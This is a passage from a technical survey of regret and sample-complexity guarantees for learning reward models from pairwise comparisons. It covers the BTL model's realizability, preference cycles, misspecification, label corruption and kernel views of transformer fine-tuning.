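The theorem covers many *f-divergences*, which are penalties that average a convex function f of the ratio u = π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses drawn from π_ref. It requires the optimal policy to give every response positive probability, which excludes total variation and the plain chi-squared divergence. The definition of A reduces to the largest value of 1/(u·f″(u)) over the possible optimal policies.

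| Penalty | 1/(u·f″(u)) |
|---|---|
| KL | 1 |
| KL plus chi-squared | 1/(1 + 2u) |
| Jensen-Shannon | 1 + u |
| Forward KL, with policy and reference exchanged | u |

Adding the chi-squared term keeps A below 1, but forward KL can make it very large. Suppose one response has reward 1 and a reference probability of 10^(−10), and all others have reward 0. With τ = 1, the best policy under forward KL multiplies the probability of the good response by 100,000, so A is at least 100,000. Long texts can have far smaller reference probabilities, so a "logarithmic regret" bound can still include a constant that is exponential in the length of the response.

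The next table leaves out constants and most logarithms. M is the number of functions or policies in the class.

| Method | What measures complexity | Main assumption | Guarantee | What can be exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinMaxDB | Number of arms K and log M | True preference function in the class | Best-response regret of √(K·T·log M) | K, if every text is an arm |
| AURORA | K, confidence radius β and eluder dimension D at accuracy Δ | True preference function in the class; a minimum gap Δ for the faster rate | Regret of √(KβT) or K²β²D/Δ, whichever is smaller | K, and D in the faster rate |
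| XPO | Coverability C and log M | Best regularized policy in the class | Final error of e^(2R)·√(C·log M/T) | C, and the dependence on reward range R |
| Greedy sampling with KL | D and log M | True reward in the class, fixed penalty τ | Regularized regret of e^(2/τ)·D·log(MT)/τ for one response | Dependence on 1/τ, and D in the published bound |
| Optimism with f-divergences | D, log M and penalty constant A | True reward in the class, fixed penalty τ, a suitable divergence | Regularized regret of A·D·log(MT)/τ | D, and A for some divergences |

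## What it means to assume the true reward is in the class

Most of the guarantees so far assume realizability, meaning that the true function belongs to the learner's class. Zhang and colleagues state this as a single assumption about the reward function r*. Their setup has already assumed that one function r* governs every choice and that the link function is the sigmoid. Real choices can therefore depart from the theory in three ways:

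- Raters want different things, so no single reward function describes their choices.
- One reward function exists, but the sigmoid does not turn its gaps into the right probabilities.
- The BTL model is correct, but no setting of the network computes the true rewards.

A larger network can repair only the last of these.

Inattentive raters can be enough to make the link function wrong. Suppose three answers have rewards 8, 4 and 0, and raters follow the BTL model except that they flip a coin in 2% of comparisons. The best answer then beats the middle one 97.2% of the time, and the middle one beats the worst equally often. A BTL model that fits these two results predicts that the worst answer beats the best once in about 1,200 comparisons, but it actually wins once in 97. The reward function still ranks the answers correctly, and a link function that allows for the coin flips would fit.

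Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give an exact condition for the BTL model to fit. Each answer a must have a positive number h(a) such that the odds of a beating b are h(a)/h(b). The reward is then log h, and the odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c.

Testing this condition requires at least three answers to the same prompt. If raters compare only one pair per prompt and neither answer wins every time, some reward function fits the data perfectly. Such data can show that a particular network is too limited, but not that the BTL model is wrong.

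### How two groups of raters produce a cycle

Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer. For 40% of raters, who want brevity, the rewards are 6, 3 and 0. For the other 60%, who mildly prefer detail, they are 0, 1 and 2. Each rater follows the BTL model exactly, as in the setup of *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), and the learner asks a random rater for each comparison.

| Comparison | Brevity group | Detail group | All raters |
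|---|---|---|---|
| Short beats medium | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Medium beats long | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Long beats short | 0.002 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

A majority prefers short to medium, medium to long, and long to short. No reward function can produce this cycle with any increasing link function. The cycle arises because the brevity group is already almost certain when answers differ by one step in length, so a second step hardly changes its choices. But the second step raises the detail group's probability of choosing the longer answer from 0.73 to 0.88.

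Any BTL model gets at least one of the three probabilities wrong by about 0.038, even if its network can represent every reward function.

With two groups of equal size, majority cycles are impossible, but the BTL model still fails. Short beats medium 61% of the time and medium beats long 61% of the time, but short beats long only 56% of the time. Under any single reward function, the last figure would be at least as large as the others.

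Pukdee and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood finds the BTL model closest to the true preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often raters compare it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards rank answers by their *Borda count*, the sum of their win probabilities against the alternatives. The counts here are 1.013 for short, 1.000 for medium and 0.987 for long, and the fitted rewards of neighboring answers differ by only 0.017. Averaging the two groups' rewards instead gives a difference of 0.6.

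A group can strongly object to the Borda winner, although *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it as a compromise to which no group strongly objects. In this example, the short answer wins even though the detail group would pick the long one over it 88% of the time.

A dueling bandit algorithm chooses its own pairs, so it influences which rewards it learns. The short answer ranks highest if the algorithm never compares long with short, the medium answer if it never compares short with medium, and the long answer if it never compares medium with long. Two-arm regret is also ambiguous in this setting, because it is defined by a true reward and each group has its own.

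### What comparison data can test

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, collected two judgments from the same rater on each of 75 comparisons. Raters favored the same response both times in 68.0% of the comparisons, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points because the sample was small. The rate was 73.9% when the rater had first called one response much better and 58.6% when the rater had first called it slightly better.

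This inconsistency does not contradict the BTL model, which predicts some. Under the model, a reward gap of 1.4 means that a rater picks the better response with probability 0.8. If she chooses independently each time, she agrees with herself in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. The result shows that the choices are noisy, but not whether they depend on an underlying reward function.

Disagreement between raters is harder to interpret, because an even split can mean that everyone is indifferent or that two groups have opposite preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five judgments per sample from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, but an estimate of a preference probability from five judgments has a standard error of about 0.22. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gathered 31,250 annotations, with 25 quality ratings for each response that raters scored on its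 own. Twenty-five judgments of a pair would reduce the standard error to 0.1. Establishing the 53% majority in the example above at two standard errors would require about 1,150 raters for that pair.

Published cycle rates for human raters of language-model answers are hard to find, but *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports them for language models judging long answers. GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7% of the three-answer sets that could be tested, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%.

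Even these rates would not refute the BTL model if the judges answered with some randomness. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, independent BTL choices form a cycle 12.7% of the time, and with three equal rewards, 25% of the time. A better test is whether cycles are equally common in both directions. Under the BTL model, the cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a is as likely as its reverse, because the odds around the loop multiply to 1. In the example with two groups, one direction has probability 0.156 and the other 0.099. A researcher would have to repeat the same three comparisons many times to detect this difference.

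*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studies such repeated choices, again by language models rather than people. It finds that a mixture of several consistent rankings predicts a model's choices better and can explain apparent cycles. If people also judge by different standards on different occasions, even a single rater's choices could violate the BTL model. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a test of whether a set of comparisons fits the model, which could be run on human data with enough repeated pairs.

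Developers may also remove evidence against the BTL model before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) accepts that human preferences are often intransitive and uses the BTL model as a smooth approximation. Its data pipeline looks for cycles and near-ties, and corrects or down-weights labels that conflict with a reward model trained to match human judgments. A good BTL fit to the resulting data is therefore only weak evidence that the model describes the raters' original choices.

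Pukdee and colleagues prove that the BTL model is correct whenever the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two separate distributions. A developer can arrange this by taking preferred responses from a good generator and rejected ones from a bad generator. But the resulting reward measures how much more likely the good generator was than the bad one to write a response, which may not be what people want.

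Accuracy on held-out preferences does not directly measure realizability either. If raters pick the better answer 80% of the time, the true reward function also scores only 80%. The fully fine-tuned model of Yang and colleagues, which reached 72.1%, could be close to the highest accuracy possible on its test or far below it. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between rewards. Doubling all rewards leaves accuracy unchanged but raises a preference probability from 0.73 to 0.88.

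Comparing two classes on the same test is more informative. Yang and colleagues' fully fine-tuned model outperformed their frozen one, which suggests that the true reward function is not in the frozen class. It may not be in the fully fine-tuned class either.

### What a small misfit adds to regret

Suppose the BTL model is correct, but the class is slightly too small to contain the true reward function. The *misspecification error* ε is the distance from the true reward function to the closest member of the class, where distance is the largest difference between the two functions on any response.

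Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, study what this does to linear bandits with numerical rewards. When the available arms change from round to round, their regret bound is, apart from logarithms,

d·√T + ε·√d·T.

The second term grows in proportion to T, so the average regret is no longer guaranteed to approach zero.

| Rounds T | Learning term per round | Misfit term per round |
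|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 40,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 200,000 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The misfit term overtakes the learning term at T = d/ε² = 40,000. From then on, more data improves the bound very little.

The factor √d appears because small errors add up when the learner extrapolates. Suppose it has tried 100 arms that each have a different single feature, and each reward is 0.05 higher than the best linear function predicts. A new arm has all 100 features with weight 0.1. The learner's prediction for it is too high by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, ten times the misfit on any arm it has tried.

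The linear dueling proof gives a similar result. An error of ε in each reward changes the gap between two rewards by at most 2ε and the preference probability by at most ε/2. These errors add to the rater's noise in the equation for θ̂ and can increase the confidence radius by κ·(ε/2)·√T. The widths still sum to about √(dT), so multiplying that sum by the increase in the radius adds a term of order κ·ε·√d·T to the regret.

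To obtain such a bound, the learner has to widen its confidence set, which requires knowing ε. Lattimore and colleagues give an example of what happens without this change to LinUCB, a standard optimistic algorithm for linear bandits. The true weights are close to (1/2, −1/2). In the first half of the rounds, the only arms have feature vectors (ε, 0) and (0, ε), and an error of ε in their rewards reverses both signs, so the estimate approaches (−1/2, 1/2). In the second half, the learner can choose between an arm with features (2, 1), whose reward is about 0.5, and an arm with reward 0. It estimates the first arm's reward as about −0.5 and always picks the second. It therefore loses about 0.5 in each of these rounds however small ε is, provided the first half is long enough for the confidence set to become narrow around the wrong estimate.

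Adding a suitable bonus fixes this when ε is known. In 2019 Lattimore and colleagues knew of no algorithm with a similar guarantee for unknown ε.

For general classes, the eluder argument replaces d with the eluder dimension D, so the added term is of order κ·ε·√D·T. With D = 10^14, as for a single ReLU with 20 features, even a misfit of one in a million makes the bound vacuous. In MinMaxDB's regression approach, the regret added by misfit does not depend on the network's complexity. If the average comparison result F is not in the class, but some function in the class is within ε of F on every pair, the misfit adds at most ε²·T to the squared error in the proof. With K arms and exploration tuned for this error, best-response regret rises by at most √(5K)·ε per round, or about 9ε for sixteen drafts.

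### When nearly correct features do not help

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that a seemingly good approximation can be almost useless for choosing actions. With sequences of H actions and d known features, a learner may need a number of trials exponential in H, even if linear functions of the features predict the value of every policy with an error of order √(H/d). The result also covers neural networks that can represent these linear functions, since enlarging the class does not make the problem easier.

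Lattimore and colleagues adapt the central argument to a single choice. Random feature vectors of length 1 are nearly at right angles when there are many features. Suppose one arm, a*, has reward 1 and all other arms have reward 0. If the weight vector equals the feature vector of a*, the linear prediction is 1 for a* and close to 0 for every other arm. With a million arms and 1,000 features, some set of feature vectors keeps the error below 0.34. But the same vectors work equally well for any choice of a*, so they don't help the learner find the good arm, which takes about 500,000 tries on average.

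Accepting a worse arm can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. With 1,000 features and exact rewards, finding an arm within 2ε of the best can take at least 1.8 × 10^13 queries, but roughly 7,700 well-chosen queries are enough to find one within about 91ε of the best.

Lattimore and colleagues also use this construction to show that the factor √d is unavoidable up to logarithms, though those logarithms matter at moderate sizes. With 100 features, ε = 0.05 and about 80,000 arms, their lower bound on regret over 40,000 rounds is about 0.05 per round, a tenth of the misfit term in the upper bound.

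Du and colleagues argue that their hard cases are not pathological, because almost any random features produce them. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, counter that someone who knows nothing about the reward can construct these features, so the features carry no useful information about it. The construction requires ε·√d to be at least √(8·log(number of arms)). For rewards between 0 and 1, Van Roy and Dong prove that when ε·√d is at most 0.01, a learner can find an arm within 0.25 of the best in a number of trials roughly proportional to d.

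With 100 features and ε = 0.05, ε·√d is 0.5, which falls between these two regimes. Van Roy and Dong's full condition would then guarantee only an arm within 2.3 of the best, which is meaningless when rewards are between 0 and 1. The features of a pretrained language model are not random, so the reply seems closer to the case of reward models. But applying its guarantee requires knowing the largest error on any response, which can't be determined from average accuracy on a test set.

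Lattimore and colleagues note that in ordinary prediction, where training and test examples come from the same distribution, the average squared error after n examples is of order d/n + ε², with the misfit term ε² not multiplied by d. A bandit learner, by contrast, seeks out the arm with the highest prediction, which may be where the approximation is worst.

### Treating misfit as flipped labels

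Another approach is to assume that most choices follow the model and limit the damage from the rest. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, let an adversary see each pair and the rater's choice and then flip up to C of the T labels. Their algorithm, RCDB, assumes linear rewards and chooses pairs by the joint score from the linear setting. It weights each comparison by

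min(1, α/width),

where the width is that of the pair just before the comparison.

A flipped label does most harm on a wide pair, because the learner has little other data about that direction. The weight limits the effect of each flip on the estimate to α, so C flips can shift it by at most α·C. With α proportional to 1/C, the confidence radius stays about as small as it would be without flips. The cost is that the learner gives less weight to honest answers about wide pairs too. Written with κ as the inverse slope, the regret bound is

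κ·d·(√T + C),

apart from logarithms. Di, He and Gu prove a matching lower bound for general link functions. Their version for the sigmoid removes κ from the √T term but not from the term with C, because the adversary can flip labels where the sigmoid is nearly flat.

A misfit in the reward function can also be treated as label corruption, although the theorem was not designed for this. If the true preference probability differs from the model's by 0.025, flipping an average of 2.5% of the model's labels reproduces the true choices. A reward error of ε = 0.05 can cause a difference of this size on every pair. Over 40,000 comparisons, C is then about 1,000, and d·C is 100,000 for 100 features. The learning term d·√T is 20,000, and the direct analysis of misspecification adds another 20,000. Ignoring κ, the corruption bound is therefore much worse than the direct one when the misfit is small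 but present on every pair.

It works better for rare errors. The rate remains κ·d·√T as long as C, the number of flipped labels, is at most about √T. For 40,000 comparisons, that allows about 200 flips, or 0.5% of the labels. If raters misclick 1% of the time, C is about 400, which exceeds this limit.

RCDB also needs the expected number of flips as an input. If the actual number is lower, the regret bound still depends on the expected number. If it is higher, the regret can grow linearly with T. Setting the expected number to √T does not worsen the rate, but Di, He and Gu cite a proof for linear bandits that no algorithm that is near-optimal without corruption can keep regret sublinear at every corruption level of order √T or more.

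### Doing without a reward function

A *general preference model* assigns a probability to each pair directly and requires only that the probabilities of a beating b and b beating a sum to 1. It can represent the cycle among the short, medium and long answers, as well as any mixture of raters that does not change over time.

When preferences form a cycle, no answer is best, so learning requires a different goal. Wu and colleagues treat the choice of responses as a game between two policies, each with a KL penalty, and aim for its *Nash equilibrium*, a policy that no opponent can beat on average. Without the penalty, the equilibrium policy in the example gives the short answer 37% of the time, the medium one 26% and the long one 37%, and it wins half of its comparisons against each of the three. Regret measures how far a policy falls short against its strongest opponent, and the logarithmic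 bound for greedy sampling also holds for this measure.

Wu and colleagues still assume realizability, since their finite class must contain the true preference function. A preference function can vary in more ways than a reward function. Sixteen responses to one prompt have 15 independent reward gaps but 120 pairwise probabilities. A practical model has to restrict these probabilities, and the restriction can again exclude the true function.

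*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) gives an example with synthetic data based on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated model responses. For each prompt, one response beats three others, and those three form a cycle because each pair is judged on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. A single ranking can get at most five of the six pairs right. A general preference model with two dimensions also failed to learn the cycle, while a model that represents rankings and cycles separately reached higher accuracy. Because the cycles were built into the data, the experiment tests what these models can represent and doesn't measure how often people's preferences are cyclic.

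A mixture of several reward functions is a middle option between one reward function and a general preference model. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes several hidden groups of raters, each with its own BTL model, and lets their weights depend on the prompt. Two groups are enough to reproduce the cycle in the example exactly. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify such groups, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses. Even if the learner knew the groups, someone would still have to decide how much each group's reward should count.

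All of these extensions enlarge the class, which can reduce ε. But a larger class also has a larger covering number and possibly a larger eluder dimension, so the learner needs more comparisons before it benefits from the smaller ε.

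## What fine-tuned transformers satisfy and what they do not

The number of comparisons a learner needs grows with the size of its reward class, and for a language model that size depends on which weights the developer trains. MinMaxDB's guarantee is the easiest to test because it depends on only three quantities. Ignoring constants, its regret bound is √(K·T·log M), where K is the number of arms, T the number of comparisons and M the number of functions in the class.

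### Comparisons needed for three reward models

Best-response regret is at most 1 per round, so the bound is uninformative until it falls below T. This happens at T = K·log M, where K is the number of responses per prompt and M is the number of functions. If each trained weight is rounded to one of 10,000 values, a model with p trained weights has 10,000^p settings, so log M is about 9.2·p. With four responses per prompt, the bound becomes informative only after about 37 comparisons per trained weight.

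Suppose a language model has 7 billion weights and a final hidden state of 4,096 numbers. A developer can train all the weights or only a linear head on the final hidden state. Low-rank adapters are between these two in size. Rank-8 adapters on two matrices in each of 32 layers have about 4 million weights.

| Trained part | Trained weights | Comparisons before the bound falls below T | Bound on average regret after 400,000 | After 26 million |
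|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 4,096 | 150,000 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Low-rank adapters | 4 million | 1.5 × 10^8 | 19 | 2.4 |
| Whole network | 7 billion | 2.6 × 10^11 | 800 | 100 |

The last two columns correspond to real datasets. Yang and colleagues trained on up to 400,000 comparisons, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* used about 26 million, labeled through a largely automated pipeline. Even the larger dataset is about six times too small for the adapters and 10,000 times too small for the whole network. The table also understates how many comparisons are needed, because it omits a factor of 40 inside the square root of MinMaxDB's full bound. With that factor, even the linear head needs 6 million comparisons.

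Only the linear head has a useful bound on existing data, but its function class is also the most likely to exclude the true reward function. Even the frozen model of Yang and colleagues, which has a more flexible, nonlinear head, did not improve with ten times the data. If the best linear head's predictions of average comparison results are off by 0.1, this misfit can add 0.45 to the average regret with four arms. After 26 million comparisons, that misfit term is almost six times the learning term in the table, and more data reduces only the learning term.

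### Why counting weights may be too pessimistic

Counting weights treats every setting of the network as a separate candidate, but many settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the function unchanged. Fine-tuning may also only reach settings close to the pretrained one. *Norm-based bounds* use the size of the weights, or of their change during fine-tuning, instead of the number of weights.

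Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights so little that each reward gap is linear in the change. Let S be the length of the weight change that produces the true reward function, let G be the greatest length of a pair's gradient difference, and let R = S·G. The learner starts at the pretrained weights and takes one gradient step on the log loss after each comparison. By the standard analysis of online gradient descent, its total log loss exceeds that of the true reward function by at most R·√T on average. The squared error in the average comparison result is at most twice the excess log loss, so these errors sum to at most 2R·√T. Putting this into MinMaxDB's proof gives

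regret ≤ √(10·K·R) · T^(3/4).

The number of weights does not appear in this bound. With four arms, the bound falls below T after 40,000 comparisons if R = 5, after 16 million if R = 100 and after 1.6 billion if R = 1,000. These figures include the constants, so for R = 5 the bound for the whole network falls below T after fewer comparisons than the weight-counting bound for the linear head. However, the bound on average regret shrinks more slowly, and reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many comparisons instead of 100 times.

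R is at least the largest change that fine-tuning has to make to a reward gap. Like the kernel norm, it can be far larger if two responses have similar gradients but very different rewards. There seem to be no published estimates of R for reward models, so it is unclear which of the three figures is realistic.

Norm-based bounds also exist for transformers whose output is not linear in the weight change. *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2022) bounds the covering numbers of transformers using the norms of their weight matrices. These bounds grow logarithmically with the length of the text but exponentially with the number of layers. If each of 32 layers contributes a factor of 2, the product is about 4 billion.

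The *intrinsic dimension* of a fine-tuning task is how many numbers a developer must adjust to fine-tune a model well. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained a short list of numbers, which a fixed random projection converted into changes to all the weights. For RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, 200 numbers were enough to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a test of recognizing paraphrases. At 37 comparisons per number, a class with 200 adjustable numbers would need only about 7,400 comparisons.

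The 90% threshold is too lenient for preference data, though. Yang and colleagues' fully fine-tuned model reached 72.1%, and 90% of that is 64.9%, barely above the 63.8% their frozen model reached. A useful threshold for reward models would have to require nearly all of the improvement over frozen features, and the dimension needed to meet it could be much larger.

### Kernel behavior in fine-tuning

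The norm-based calculation and the neural regret bounds both need a network that stays nearly linear in its weights during training. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning meets this condition in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022), using RoBERTa-base and 14 classification tasks. They gave the model 16 or 64 examples per label and repeated each test with five random training sets. They framed each task as a fill-in-the-blank problem. For example, the model judged a film review by completing "It was" with "great" or "terrible". They compared ordinary fine-tuning with kernel regression, which uses the gradients at the pretrained weights as fixed features.

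The table gives accuracies for some of the tasks with 64 examples per label and stochastic gradient descent.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 |
| MR, sentiment | 85.6 | 86.4 | −0.8 |
| QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question | 72.8 | 67.3 | 5.5 |
| MNLI, whether one sentence implies another | 68.7 | 60.4 | 8.3 |
| SNLI, same question on other data | 77.3 | 65.5 | 11.8 |
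| TREC, type of question | 93.2 | 77.8 | 15.4 |

The kernel solved 12 of the 14 tasks, meaning that it achieved at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance. On eight tasks, fine-tuning itself also behaved like a kernel method, meaning that a linearized version of the fine-tuned model kept at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and the gradient features stayed roughly the same. Malladi and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand. The regret proof is far stricter, allowing a linearization error of only about 1/T.

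A reward model judges a response in relation to a prompt, which seems closer to the sentence-pair tasks than to sentiment. The kernel did worse on the sentence-pair tasks, and on five of the six it fell further behind fine-tuning as the training set grew from 16 to 64 examples per label. On SNLI, the difference grew from 7.9 to 11.8 points. These training sets had at most 192 examples for a task with three labels, and reward models train on thousands of times as many.

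The learning rate also affects whether fine-tuning behaves like a kernel method. On AG News, a dataset for classifying news stories by topic, the kernel did well, but fine-tuning with the Adam optimizer did not show kernel behavior. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have produced it, but they used a larger one because it gave the best accuracy in their search. Developers who tune their reward models for accuracy may leave the kernel regime in the same way.

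Where fine-tuning does follow a kernel, the results help explain why low-rank adapters work. An adapter is the product of two small matrices, one initialized randomly and the other at zero. Its initial gradient is therefore a random projection of the full gradient, and random projections approximately preserve inner products. Malladi and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large adapter has nearly the same kernel as the full network on the training examples, and that the required size grows only logarithmically with the number of examples. The effective dimension computed from the full network's gradients would then also describe the adapter.

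### New heads and noisy labels

Malladi and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning a very wide transformer behaves like training a kernel model if the pretrained model already nearly solves the task. The proof requires that, before any fine-tuning, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output approaches zero on every example as the width grows. They point out that a model with a new, randomly initialized head cannot satisfy this condition. A standard reward model has such a head. A head initialized at zero also fails the condition, because every predicted reward gap is then 0 and the derivative is 0.5 in absolute value on every comparison, at any width.

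Even a perfect reward model would fail the condition under the BTL model, because the labels are random. If the better response wins 80% of the time, the derivative is −0.2 when it wins and 0.8 when it loses. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so reward models may still show kernel behavior, but this theorem gives no reason to expect it.

The experiments also suggest that the choice of head affects how closely the kernel matches fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues replaced the fill-in-the-blank format with a new classification head, which they trained on frozen features before fine-tuning the rest. The kernel then trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 points on tasks where the difference had been at most 3. A reward model that scores a response by the probability of a word such as "good" would be closer to the fill-in-the-blank format, where the gap was smaller, than one with a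 new head.

A new head can also remove most of the gradient features. Let the reward be w·φ(x), where w is the head and φ(x) is the final hidden state. The gradient with respect to w is φ(x), but the gradient with respect to the weights inside the transformer is linear in w. If w starts at zero, all the inner gradients are zero, and the linearized model is exactly a linear head on frozen features. Doubling w quadruples the inner weights' contribution to the kernel. The effective dimension of a pretrained reward model therefore depends on how the developer initializes the head, even though that choice has nothing to do with how hard the reward is to learn.

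### Linearization results from 2026

Newer work addresses some of these obstacles, though none of it covers preference learning. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) keep the model near its linearization by adding the penalty (λ/2)·‖θ − θ_0‖² to a squared-error loss, where θ_0 now stands for the pretrained weights. They bound how far the weights can move and use this to bound the difference between the fine-tuned model and its linearized version. They also tested low-rank adapters on language models and found a strong correlation between the kernel's eigenvalues and performance after fine-tuning.

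Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' bound on the difference grows in proportion to training time, so it becomes useless for a model trained to convergence. Their bound on the distance does not grow, and it implies that the two models' outputs on the training data differ by at most a constant divided by λ. But a very large λ makes the models agree mainly because neither can learn much, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues warn that too strong a penalty can reduce performance.

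The required penalty λ may also be incompatible with low regret. Their theorem covers all of training only if λ is at least proportional to the model's initial error times its sensitivity to the weights, both measured over all the training data. Each of these can grow like √n with n examples, so λ may have to grow like n. If λ grows in proportion to the number of comparisons T, the kernel norm term in NDB's regret bound also grows like T, and the bound no longer guarantees any learning.

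*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) analyzes attention layers and pretrained weights directly, without assuming that the pretrained model already solves the task. Under its conditions, the linearization error is at most of order 1/√width, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the same rate held for NDB, an error of 1/T would require a width of about T², where T is the number of comparisons. For 1,000 comparisons, that is a million, compared with 10^42 in the published theorem. For 200,000 comparisons, it is 4 × 10^10, still far above 4,096. The constants could also grow with the amount of data.

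Their network also differs from a standard transformer in that it has no positional encoding and divides attention scores by the dimension of each attention head instead of its square root. In a model with 128-dimensional heads, this change would make every score about 11 times smaller and spread attention much more evenly over the text. The proof needs this scaling to control the gradients. It also assumes a squared-error loss and training examples drawn at random, whereas a dueling bandit learner chooses which pairs to compare and sees only binary answers.

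*Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), which uses linearization to design better adapters, treats the approximation as proven for squared loss and infinitely wide networks with random weights, but supported only by experiments for pretrained language models. Nobody seems to have published a direct test on a BTL reward model. Such a test could compare a linearized model, trained with the gradients of all layers, with ordinary fine-tuning on held-out preferences. The frozen model of Yang and colleagues can't replace the linearized model because it leaves out the gradients inside the transformer.

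### A claim about reward models in RLHF

Verma and colleagues say their bound on the error of predicted reward gaps also provides a guarantee for the reward model in RLHF, which they describe as a network that takes embeddings from a pretrained language model and is trained with the same loss as NDB. Whether this claim holds depends on which part of the model the developer trains.

The claim is partly justified if the language model is frozen and only a fully connected network on top of it is trained. The pretrained weights and attention layers then only compute the network's inputs, so the theorem does not need to cover them. The network can start from random weights, as the proof assumes. The theorem's other assumptions, such as extreme width, would still have to hold.

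But this design is almost the same as that of Yang and colleagues' frozen model, which performed poorly. The theorem is consistent with this poor performance because the kernel norm is large when responses of different quality have similar embeddings, which makes the error bound too weak to be useful.

If the developer fine-tunes the transformer itself, the proof no longer applies, because it relies on lemmas about the gradients of fully connected ReLU networks near random initial weights. These lemmas don't cover attention or weights that pretraining has changed. Sun and Raskutti's results could replace some of the lemmas, but someone would first have to extend those results to the log loss and to adaptively chosen comparisons.

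The guarantee covers only responses that were available in one of the T rounds, but the next step of RLHF trains a language model to find responses with high predicted reward, and these will usually be new. For the covered pairs, the error bound is at least 7.8 times the algorithm's uncertainty measure when δ = 0.05 and λ = 1, while the reward gap can be at most 2. If a pair's scaled gradient difference has length 1, it takes about 140 comparisons in the same direction to bring the bound below 2, even if the effective dimension and the kernel norm add nothing to the bound.

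### From exact optimization to a few passes

The training procedure in the proofs also differs from the one developers use. NDB minimizes its loss until the gradient is zero, and SI-CDB finds the best-fitting reward function and then searches all plausible ones. According to Sun and Raskutti, developers usually fine-tune for two to five passes over the data, and often train reward models for only one.

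NDB's proof still holds if a small gradient remains after training. At the start of training, every comparison contributes to the gradient, and in the worst case the contributions all point in the same direction. If training reduces the gradient by a factor of roughly T, the confidence radius grows by at most about 1. Ordinary gradient descent can achieve this reduction on a nearly linear network with a penalty, but a single pass of noisy updates is not guaranteed to. In their experiments, Verma and colleagues took 50 gradient steps each time they retrained the network.

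SI-CDB also tolerates imperfect fitting. Suppose the fitted network's total log loss exceeds that of the true reward function by at most ξ. The confidence set still contains the true reward function, because it includes every function whose loss is within β of the fitted network's, and a worse fit only makes the set larger. In the proof, the limit on past excess loss rises from 4β to 4β + 2ξ, an increase of at most half if ξ is no larger than β. A researcher with a simulated rater can measure ξ by computing the loss of the true reward function. Large networks may easily keep ξ within β, since they often fit noisy training labels better than the true reward function does.

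The search for an opponent is harder to replace. If the best pair of opponent and reward function that the search finds scores lower than the true maximum by ζ, the regret bound increases by ζ in every round, or ζ·T in total. The learner can't measure ζ either, because it does not know the maximum. Zhang and colleagues suggest an approximation that

- starts from the fitted network,
- alternates between improving the network and improving the opponent,
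- keeps only networks that satisfy the confidence constraint.

They offer no guarantee for this method. A local search that starts from the fitted network may miss reward functions that fit the data equally well but give an untested response a high reward, and the optimistic rule needs to find these functions. A more thorough search would train a separate network for each possible opponent. With sixteen responses and 200,000 prompts, that means 3 million training runs, each on all the comparisons collected so far, and even these might stop at local maxima.

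Scoring pairs can also take a lot of computation. Verma and colleagues' Neural-ADB searches all available prompts for the pair with the greatest uncertainty. With 200,000 prompts and sixteen responses each, it has to score 24 million pairs before every question to the rater.

The proofs also use a penalty for moving away from the initial weights, which most reward-model training leaves out. Stopping early has a similar effect. In a linearized model with squared loss, gradient descent for time t learns a fraction 1 − e^(−μt) of the target in a direction where the kernel has eigenvalue μ, while a penalty of strength λ gives a fraction μ/(μ + λ). With λ = 1/t and μt = 1, the fractions are 63% and 50%. Both methods learn almost all of the target in directions with large eigenvalues and very little of it in directions with small ones.

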